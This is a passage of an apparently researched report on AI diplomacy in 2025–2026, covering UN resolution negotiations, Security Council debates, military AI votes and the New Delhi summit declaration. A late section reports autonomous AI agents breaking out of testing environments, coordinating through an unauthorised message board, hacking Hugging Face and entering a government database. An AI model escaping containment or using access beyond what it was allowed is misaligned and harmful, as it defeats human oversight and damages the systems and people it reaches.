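| Third revision, 24 June | A separate resolution on AI governance |
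| Fourth revision, 17 July | A negotiated declaration of common understandings |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Consultations "to agree on common understandings" |

The third revision, which the UN (2025) published in June, was the most ambitious. The proposal for a resolution became contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). CADE, a civil society project, considered the change from a negotiated declaration to consultations the most significant difference between the last draft and the adopted text. In the fourth revision, the UN (2025) had still proposed formal negotiations and a document that companies and civil society could also endorse.

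CADE does not name the governments that objected. The United States is an obvious candidate given what it told the Security Council a month later, but this is only an inference. The losers included the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, which listed "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among its priorities in its statement at the adoption (Group of 77, 2025).

Some groups outside government did not want a stronger result. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) urged that the Dialogue "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes". The rights group feared that governments would negotiate among themselves and exclude civil society. The weaker clause therefore partly suited those who distrusted the states that would write any UN rules, although it disappointed those who wanted such rules.

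The Scientific Panel changed more than the Dialogue did. In March the two ambassadors proposed 20 experts appointed by the secretary-general and a separate committee of 40 advisers elected by the Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In May they proposed a single panel of 40, chosen by an independent committee. The adopted text keeps the 40 members but drops that committee. Instead, the secretary-general recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them, so governments make the final decision.

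The Panel's task also narrowed. The first draft, as reproduced by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), called for assessments of AI's "capabilities", risks and impacts through "timely and adaptive outputs". The Assembly removed the word "capabilities" and settled on one annual summary report, with thematic briefs if the Panel thinks them necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond. An annual report is slow for an official worried about frontier models. The plan for a dedicated secretariat was also cut back to "appropriate" support within existing resources.

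Some provisions got stronger. The second revision (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the adopted text requires it. The adopted text also allows no more than two members of the same nationality, so the United States and China, which together have most of the leading developers, can fill at most four of the 40 seats.

Developing countries made their largest gains on capacity-building. The June draft mentioned the subject only as "capacity gaps" in a list of topics for the Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China said that it could not support that draft, according to Global Partners Digital. By the end of the month, the phrase had become a clause on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and a new item on open-source software and open models had appeared.

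These gains suggest that the bloc negotiated well on development but less well on power. Its members obtained more promises of help and a Dialogue that every state can attend, but not the formal result they wanted from the Dialogue or a guarantee that it would continue. The Assembly "may" consider the future of both bodies when it reviews the Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027.

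The non-military limit also became stricter with each draft. It first appeared only in a description of the Compact, then covered the resolution, and finally covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" as well. Global Partners Digital objected in June that the limit risked excluding many dual-use systems with clear implications for human rights.

Denmark, speaking for the EU, called the consensus "a strong signal to the world", and the UN's summary of the meeting records no request for a vote on the resolution. That same morning, the United States requested a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. Its silence on the AI resolution is notable because it was evidently willing to stand alone. Perhaps American officials thought the negotiators had made the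 two bodies harmless enough. In February 2026, however, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's members.

### The Security Council debates

Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, four months before Bletchley. The American delegate warned against using AI to censor or repress people. China's ambassador wanted the UN to play a central part in setting principles, and Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion. The United States held another debate in December 2024, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. At that point Washington still treated the UN as a useful place to promote its own ideas about AI.

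South Korea organised the debate of 24 September 2025 as the main event of its month as Council president, according to What's In Blue's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yoshua Bengio told members that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that they should plan for this even if the probability was small. The UN's automatic transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), shows how differently governments responded.

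Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject" all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", a phrase quoted in the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. He listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations, dismissing the frontier safety frame and much of the rights frame. He instead offered an export programme through which partners could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology.

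The offer directly addressed the fear of dependence, though a sceptical buyer might doubt that a system is sovereign when another country supplies all its parts. Kratsios's objection also went further than the UN's actual plans, since Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel and the Dialogue no control, centralized or otherwise. The administration may have worried about what these bodies could become, or simply disliked the principle. Kratsios still spoke in favour of diplomacy and deals between governments.

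China's executive vice-minister of foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu, took almost the opposite position on institutions. He wanted the UN to play "a central role" in governing AI and welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue. He asked states to keep AI under human control, asked the Council to pay attention to its misuse by terrorists, and promised 200 training and support programmes for developing countries. He also condemned "erecting high fences around a small yard", a reference to the American policy of tightly restricting a few advanced technologies. His speech touched on nearly every framing of AI risk, and its main demand of any particular government was that the United States lift its restrictions.

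Russia objected to discussing AI in the Security Council. Its representative did not see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate, and complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" among the 15 members. Since Russia has a veto, that complaint is hard to take entirely at face value. He also warned that a race to outpace rivals without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Russia was thus closer to Bengio than to Kratsios on the danger but, like the United States, resisted giving the Council a larger role.

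Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, said the subject of AI was "quite visceral" for Africans because new ships had carried Africans into slavery and gunpowder had devastated the continent. He asked the UN to help build a fairer system of governance because a few countries and companies held so much of the technology. He also wanted technology transfer and a worldwide survey of how armed forces use AI. Kabba saw exclusion as a security problem because wider inequality could worsen the causes of conflict.

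Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, was more concerned with war. He said that in that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area before striking) against another. He argued from this that AI makes it easier to use force and leaves less time for diplomacy, and he wanted a ban on applications without meaningful human control. He also praised China's capacity-building resolution and said that AI "must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly".

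Both men combined frames that the General Assembly had kept separate. Developing countries had accepted a strict line between civil and military AI in the Assembly, partly because it made agreement on assistance possible, but they had no reason to keep to it in the Council. In one of the sharper examples, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa rejected being a "lab rat" for these technologies, especially in the military domain.

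### Votes on military AI

States did vote on the Assembly's resolutions about weapons, which started in the First Committee. Most concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea led a broader resolution, the first on AI in the military domain as a whole.

| Date of final vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
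|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2024 | AI in the military domain | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The enormous majorities are less impressive because Russia voted against all four resolutions, while India opposed the first and China abstained on it. A ban that these countries ignored would leave many of the world's most capable armies free to build the weapons. Russia has preferred to keep the subject in a group of experts in Geneva that works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

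None of these resolutions was binding either, and they mainly asked for reports and consultations. So their non-binding status cannot fully explain why the civil resolutions passed without a vote. Governments evidently thought talks on weapons could lead to binding rules. Guterres was asking for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, while nobody of comparable standing was calling in the Assembly for a treaty on civil AI.

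The votes also show a change in the US position that consensus would have hidden. The United States supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but, like Russia, voted against the one on autonomous weapons in December 2025. That autumn, it had told the First Committee that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive".

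## New Delhi, February 2026: a declaration without the words risk or safety

A few months after American diplomats spoke against UN control of AI, the United States joined China, Russia and 85 other parties in endorsing a declaration on AI. India drafted the declaration for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which opened on 16 February 2026. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "rights".

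### India's agenda

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. It was also far larger than the earlier ones, with more than 300,000 people registered. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The Brookings researchers, who attended, thought the event was more of a trade show than a policy conference.

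India arranged the agenda under three principles, called sutras (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, called chakras. The groups dealt with skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, energy-efficient systems, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026*, a government briefing published by the Press Information Bureau on 8 February 2026, reports that over 100 countries took part in the groups.

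The briefing also shows what India meant by access. The government rents out computing power for less than 100 rupees an hour, which it says is under half the usual price abroad. Farmers can use a voice chatbot in 11 regional languages to ask about a state payment scheme, and they send it more than 20,000 queries a day. These are the government's own figures, but the services explain the agenda fairly well, because a ministry that runs them worries about the price of chips and about models that understand only a few languages.

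Many delegates also talked about sovereignty, by which they meant some control over the AI their countries depend on. President Macron said France and India were both determined not to rely on a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, instead defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology", which in his account was mostly American. Washington offered a $200 million AI package for the Indo-Pacific and a "Tech Corps" to help partner countries use AI.

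India had not planned to leave out frontier risk. Before the summit, an Indian organiser said that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table", according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. But this was one of seven groups, and DGA Group found that political and industry leaders hardly mentioned weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control in public discussions. These subjects came up mainly at side events.

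### What the endorsers agreed

The final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section for each working group. In most sections, the endorsers first recognise that something is useful and then "take note" of a voluntary initiative. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means acknowledging it without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

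The "Secure and Trusted AI" section is the only one about danger. Its first sentence describes secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". On this reasoning, AI should be secure because people will otherwise be slow to use it. The endorsers then note that understanding "the potential security aspects" remains important, but they don't name any. The phrase could refer to hackers stealing a model, terrorists using one or a system escaping human control. A government that worries about none of these could also accept it.

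The endorsers listed remedies: voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for making AI trustworthy. In Entman's terms, they recommended remedies without defining the problem or blaming anyone for it. At Bletchley, governments had at least agreed that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm.

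The declaration says even less about rights than about danger. It does not mention discrimination, privacy or surveillance, and its endorsers undertake to respect only "national sovereignty" and "national laws". The section on work covers training people for an AI economy but does not mention those who might lose their jobs. The declaration does acknowledge AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, and calls for efficient systems in response.

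### How the words disappeared

Diplomats had settled the text well before the leaders arrived. On 10 February the Council of the EU, where member governments meet, gave delegations a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version differs from that draft only in spelling, grammar and punctuation, apart from the blanks left for the list of endorsers. On 13 February the Council circulated the same text again as the one the European Commission would endorse.

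The bargaining therefore came earlier, probably in the preceding four weeks. In a document dated 15 January, the Commission announced that it intended to enter discussions on a declaration (Austrian Parliament, *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). A Council working party had the summit on its agenda for 29 January (Council of the EU, *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda*, 2026). The February draft is marked "revised" on its cover page, so there was at least one earlier version, but it does not seem to be public.

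India's own documents partly show what changed. IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) describes an official pre-summit event on 11 December 2025 that still had a session on an "AI Safety Commons". The government briefing of 8 February, two days before the revised draft, also used words that the declaration lacks.

| India's wording before the summit | Wording in the declaration |
|---|---|
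| Safe and Trusted AI | Secure and Trusted AI |
| AI Safety Commons | Trusted AI Commons |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Access for Social Empowerment |
| AI that "safeguards rights" | No equivalent |
| "Environmentally sustainable AI" and climate action | Energy-efficient, resilient AI |

The table draws on a public briefing, not a negotiating draft, so it cannot prove that each phrase was once in the declaration. But the replacements follow a pattern that is hard to attribute to chance. DGA Group, a consultancy, reported that negotiators had renamed the Safety Commons and that external pressure appeared to have softened some provisions. It did not identify the governments responsible. It also found the absence of "inclusivity" notable because Prime Minister Modi had made the idea central to his speech.

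The pressure most likely came from the United States. The New Delhi text leaves out existential risk, the United Nations and the word "inclusive", all of which the Americans had reportedly objected to in Paris, and it treats the environment mostly as a matter of efficiency. The US administration had also removed "safety" from the name of its institute. But the Americans may not have asked for anything. India wanted the American endorsement that France had failed to get, and it could have guessed from the coverage of Paris which words to cut.

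Other governments had their own reasons to accept the cuts. Neither China nor Russia was likely to fight for the word "rights". Changing "safe" to "secure" may have made no difference to Chinese officials, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. The EU had the most reason to object, since it has built much of its AI law on risk and fundamental rights. But its known reservation was that some of the summit's initiatives duplicated work at the UN, and DGA Group reported that it had withheld support from them for that reason.

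### Why rivals could endorse the same text

In New Delhi Kratsios repeated that the United States rejected any global governance of AI, and said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", as ThePrint reported. Nothing in the declaration conflicts with his position. The endorsers created no institution with authority over anyone, and they referred to "existing international and other initiatives" without naming the UN.

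Brookings inferred that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal governance. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris Statement was not binding either. The vocabulary and the host had also changed. The United States was seeking closer ties with India, which signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, during the summit. The two countries also published a joint declaration that week. An American refusal to endorse India's text would have undermined this diplomacy.

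The EU described its endorsement of the same two-page declaration in terms nearly opposite to Kratsios's. According to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), the endorsement reaffirmed the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its complaint a year earlier that the Paris Statement was too weak on governance and security. The New Delhi text is vaguer on governance and has only two or three phrases on security. Perhaps Britain had lowered its expectations of the summits and preferred to work on frontier risk elsewhere. Britain published the second International AI Safety Report shortly before the summit, and Yoshua Bengio presented it in New Delhi. But the endorsement strengthens the suspicion that Britain also had unstated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris.

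Endorsing the text required no concessions from China, which had been asking for much of what was in it, such as open-source release and respect for sovereignty, since its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The endorsers also recognised that "removing structural barriers" to AI research infrastructure could help science. Beijing could again read that as a criticism of American chip controls, and Washington as a reference to money or electricity. China sent few people to the summit, according to DGA Group, so it evidently did not consider it important.

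Russia's complaint about Western dominance of the Security Council suggests why it could endorse the New Delhi declaration, which treats all its endorsers alike and gives none of them power over Russia. Ukraine also endorsed it, as did Israel and Iran.

### Counting the endorsers

Published figures for the number of endorsers differ because the number kept rising after the summit. On 20 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that the organisers held back the release to gain more signatures. They had fixed the wording by then.

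The declaration had 88 endorsers when India released it on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Malay Mail (2026) reported that these were 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. Bangladesh then joined, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes it in a list of 89. A ministry statement that MLex (2026) reported on 23 February also gave 89. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia joined later, and the foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries.

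Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, many more than signed in Paris but slightly fewer than half the members of the UN. Although the declaration is about spreading AI to poorer countries, only 12 of Africa's 54 states endorsed it, compared with all 27 EU states. Nigeria and South Africa did not endorse it, though their reasons may have been unrelated to the text.

### What companies promised

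India also obtained a set of voluntary promises from AI developers, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI were among the signatories, according to DGA Group. They undertook to do two things, which Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also reported:

- They would use anonymised data on how people use their products to build better evidence about AI's effects on jobs and skills.
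- They would extend the testing of their models to more languages.

Unlike the Seoul pledge, the New Delhi promises contain no condition under which a company would hold back a model. They are also much easier to keep, since each company controls its own usage data.

The promise on languages has some value for safety. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil, and a company that tests only in English would not find out. A development ministry and a safety institute can therefore both want testing in more languages, for different reasons, which makes the promise a better example of common ground than anything in the governments' own text.

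Investors' pledges attracted more attention than the declaration. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $110 billion and $100 billion respectively for AI infrastructure and energy. If they follow through, their spending will do more for India's access to computing power than the declaration.

### Has the series abandoned its purpose?

During the New Delhi meeting, TIME recalled that governments began the summits to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. By that standard the declaration fails. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, concluded that the world of Bletchley had "vanished" and that governments now treated AI as an economic asset to win. It pointed out that the New Delhi commons and playbooks create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Many people who work on AI safety had reached a similar conclusion and were focusing on other meetings,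 including a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris the following week. Its organisers favour Chinese participation.

Critics concerned with present harms were also dissatisfied. A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, described the series as a tussle between host countries' aspirations and the AI industry, in which the original safety agenda had become diluted. After the summit, the AI Now Institute criticised the declaration as too generic to protect the public. A separate Brookings article argued that societal impact had never been central to the series, which had now pushed it aside along with civil society. As in Paris, the agenda had mostly dropped frontier risk without replacing it with present harms.

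Defenders of the summit think it finally took up what most countries care about. Brookings researchers thought it showed that much of the world wants to take part in AI and fears being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. The Carnegie Endowment reported the argument that a wider agenda does not dilute AI safety, because the rest of the world will only join a safety effort that includes its concerns. On this view, international progress usually looks messy to the people involved, as it did with smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

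The ozone comparison has some merit, because a vague framework convention did precede the Montreal Protocol. But the governments that signed that convention had at least named the problem. Those in New Delhi did not, so a later agreement has less to build on.

Governments also probably did not have to leave out the dangers of AI to discuss development. India, Indonesia and Kenya had all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which describes models that evade human oversight. In 2024 the General Assembly combined testing, human rights and help for poorer countries in one resolution. India was still advertising "Safe and Trusted AI" eleven days before the leaders met. Developing countries wanted to add subjects to the agenda, but there is little sign that they wanted the dangers removed.

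They also got little of what they wanted. The declaration is about their concerns, but its endorsers promised no money, computing power or say in how the technology is governed. The endorsers took note of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources. Both the defenders' description of the summit's subject and CEPA's description of the text are therefore accurate.

### Geneva, June 2027

The theme of the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", keeps the idea of trust, which replaced "safety" in the name of India's Trusted AI Commons. The commons had not yet opened to the public when the New Delhi summit ended. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit in 2028, and DGA Group expects participants to try to show progress on the New Delhi initiatives by then.

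## The United Nations in 2026: from the Geneva dialogue to a divided vote

On 12 February 2026, four days before the New Delhi summit opened, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay voted against with it. In November, an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the Panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. This time European governments voted with the United States, even though they had backed the Panel and some of their leaders had called in September for more international oversight of AI.

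### The Panel's appointment and first report

Secretary-General Guterres proposed the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office had reviewed the candidates, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quoted him as saying the Panel would let all member states, "regardless of their technological capacity", engage on an equal footing. This matters in practice to a ministry with no staff able to test a model, which must otherwise rely on what companies and stronger governments tell it.

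The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Her list left out development, which the UN Charter covers and many members see as the main reason for UN work on AI. According to Shorouk News, she also said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the UN had chosen the experts opaquely.

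The complaint about the selection has some merit, because member states dropped the idea of an independent selection committee in 2025 and left the nominations to Guterres. The fear of authoritarian influence is harder to justify under the rules, since China can have at most two of the 40 members and the Panel cannot tell any government what to do. Washington may have been thinking ahead to a time when governments base rules on the Panel's findings.

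Only 121 of the UN's 193 members took part in the vote, including Tunisia and Ukraine, which abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying the nominee was managing a leading state-owned bank.

The governments in favour wanted different things from the Panel. China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted it to hear developing countries. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Britain's request was perhaps the most useful, because forty experts from every region are bound to disagree about how likely loss of control is. Without a way to report disagreement, they may settle for wording as vague as that of a summit declaration.

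The Panel had less than five months to prepare for the Dialogue in Geneva, which probably explains why its first report was preliminary. The Panel estimated that most AI computing power is American and most of the rest is Chinese. Countries may accept this estimate and still disagree about what it implies. A delegate from Sierra Leone can cite it as proof that two countries hold the technology, while an American official can cite it as a lead worth defending.

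### The Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. According to CADE, it includes a plenary open to companies and civil society, a segment for governments, thematic discussions and a presentation of the Panel's report. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit.

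Governments, companies, researchers and others sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

So governments disagree about AI risk with other participants as well as with each other. The ranking needs careful reading, though, because people choose whether to write to the UN about AI, and those who worry about safety may be more likely to do so. If each government counts once, developing countries will dominate the governments' ranking, because they make up most of the UN's membership. A first place for capacity-building also doesn't mean that ministries think safety is unimportant, since a ministry without computers or trained staff may reasonably believe that it needs them before it can check whether any system is safe.

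China had been courting these ministries for some time. In May, China and Zambia co-hosted a New York meeting of a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building, which drew more than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and international organisations. According to Global Times' *China calls for preventing AI from becoming 'a game'*, Ambassador Fu Cong wanted to prevent AI from becoming a game for a few wealthy countries, and a vice-minister promoted China's open-source models, which he said served 20 million developers worldwide. China's development aid also serves its commercial interest, since a ministry that learns to use AI on free Chinese models is likely to keep using them.

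Governments had no common text to negotiate in Geneva. The terms they adopted in 2025 leave consultations on common understandings to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue. The co-chairs of the first, El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary, which records participants' views without committing any government to them. Delegates therefore had little reason to fight over passages they disliked.

States had agreed mostly on process, namely to hear from the Panel every year and to meet again. The second Dialogue will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Governments will find that meeting harder, because the consultations will show whether they share any understandings.

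### Twenty-two leaders call for control

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July a swarm of autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database in June.

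The Panel described the Hugging Face attack in a thematic brief published as the General Assembly opened in September. Governments had limited the Panel to one report a year but kept the option of thematic briefs, so it could respond to a major incident in about two months, which is quick for a UN body.

On 21 September Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier models. The leaders asked for mandatory testing, incident reports, independent evaluation and common standards, and raised the possibility of a new institution. This went well beyond the non-binding testing plan that ten countries had backed at Bletchley Park.

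Twenty-two leaders represent about a ninth of the UN's membership, but the support of the presidents of South Africa and Kenya is significant because no African country had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. South Africa kept its other concerns after joining. Three days after the launch, its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI, and he linked the issue to the continent's critical minerals. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo also connected AI infrastructure to minerals, naming cobalt. Both countries have minerals that makers of AI hardware need, which gives their demand for a say more weight than an appeal to fairness alone would have.

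The UN's ability to convene states is of little use if the states with the leading AI developers stay away. The day after the launch, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Indian Express reported.

### The General Debate

About two-thirds of the statements in September's General Debate, the annual round of speeches by leaders and ministers, mentioned AI (128 of 194). A few days earlier, Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as existential threats. Mentioning AI commits a government to nothing, so the count shows how prominent the subject had become but little about what governments would do. Governments disagreed widely, as the positions of a few countries show.

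| State | Position in the debate | Closest frame |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Fear must not keep Nigeria from using AI in health care, education and farming | Development |
| India | Each nation has a right to its own models and its own way of deploying them | Inclusion, with some security |
| Türkiye | States should move faster towards a UN convention on AI | Unclear, as a treaty could serve several frames |
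| Argentina | No regulation in advance, limited liability for firms that operate AI agents, and tax incentives | Development |
| Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules | Inclusion |
| United States | The country leads China and will keep its lead, without global control | Security |

Nigeria and Argentina both objected to caution, but for different reasons. Nigeria's vice president wanted public services and economic productivity, and a government that provides those will have to spend money and probably write some rules. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to governments having any power to restrict AI, which he said would let some people "limit what everyone else can create". He offered limited liability two months after AI agents had broken into another company's systems, when a victim would naturally ask who was going to pay.

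Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Türkiye, came closest to calling for binding law, saying that a common legal framework was long overdue. Given Trump's speech the same day, the United States would be unlikely to ratify a convention.

Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, spoke of nations developing their own models, whereas the American officials who had made a similar-sounding case for sovereignty in New Delhi mostly meant that nations should buy American ones. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the global South. In November India supported the Russian draft on the UN's role, so it evidently saw no conflict between national choice and discussion at the UN.

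Several governments that wanted rules also offered venues of their own, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, the principles and code of conduct it had launched with other governments, and said it intended to host an AI summit as soon as possible. Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global principles and standards. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub that would exclude no country from AI's basic benefits. Each proposal is reasonable, but together with the Geneva summit and the second Dialogue, they give a small foreign ministry many meetings to attend in one year. That may make it harder to achieve what Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asking for, which was rules that every state had been able to shape.

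In his speech, Trump also proposed that the United States call the technology "superintelligence", saying that "artificial" made it "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Researchers had long used the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, many of them in warnings, whereas Trump used it to boast about American products. If his usage spreads, diplomats who want to discuss the dangers of superintelligence will first have to explain which meaning they intend. Trump mocked predictions that AI could "kill us all", though he said that the government would monitor the technology and use existing law where necessary.

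### France takes frontier risk to the Security Council

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September to convene a ministerial meeting on the 23rd. The Council had debated AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France therefore had to explain why a fault in a company's product was a matter of international peace.

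According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain, specifically cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. The Council already deals with the spread of dangerous weapons, so a technology that helps people make them falls within its remit.

This works well for misuse but less well for loss of control, since nobody is using an escaped agent as a weapon. The Australian case supports France's argument, however. An American company's product had entered another government's systems without anyone in Washington ordering it. Had a foreign intelligence service done the same, few people would have doubted that it was a matter between states. A government that cannot tell these two kinds of incident apart in the first hours of an attack might respond to the wrong one.

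Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI's capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted AI companies to be more transparent and said that governments could not leave protecting the public to them, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

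Michael Kratsios replied for the United States that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he added that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new international structures. He listed American steps such as testing new models with companies and coordinating repairs to software flaws, and told other governments to legislate for their own people. He said the UN's role would be to spread good practice.

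Kratsios's best argument was "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." This is a fair warning to diplomats who want to regulate systems that few of them have studied. But it also supports having a body that explains the technology to governments, and the United States had voted against appointing one seven months earlier. The national rules he preferred also have limits, since an American company's AI agent might still have entered Australia's database whatever law Australia had passed on testing agents.

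The four invited speakers were more open than Kratsios to cooperation between governments. Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the Scientific Panel, named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as threats. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had caused the trouble, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

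Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, testified that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions. An official who frames AI risk as a security problem could draw opposite conclusions from this. Defenders may need models that do not refuse to discuss hacking, but attackers will want those models for the same reason.

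China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, which was closer to France's position than to the American one. Without naming the United States, he accused "certain major Powers" of using a monopoly on technology to seek digital hegemony, and condemned exclusive blocs that force countries to choose a side. Beijing had been making this complaint about trade since 2023, but Fu presented it as a reason for the Council to act, arguing that blocs lead to incompatible technical standards, which endanger everyone's security. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) also quoted him as saying that humans must keep the final decision over military AI.

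China was less receptive to slowing down. When asked on 14 September about calls from Amodei, Elon Musk and others to slow AI development, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that spreading "threat narratives" would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. Amodei had also described Chinese AI as a threat to American national security, so Beijing had some reason to suspect that China was the one expected to slow down.

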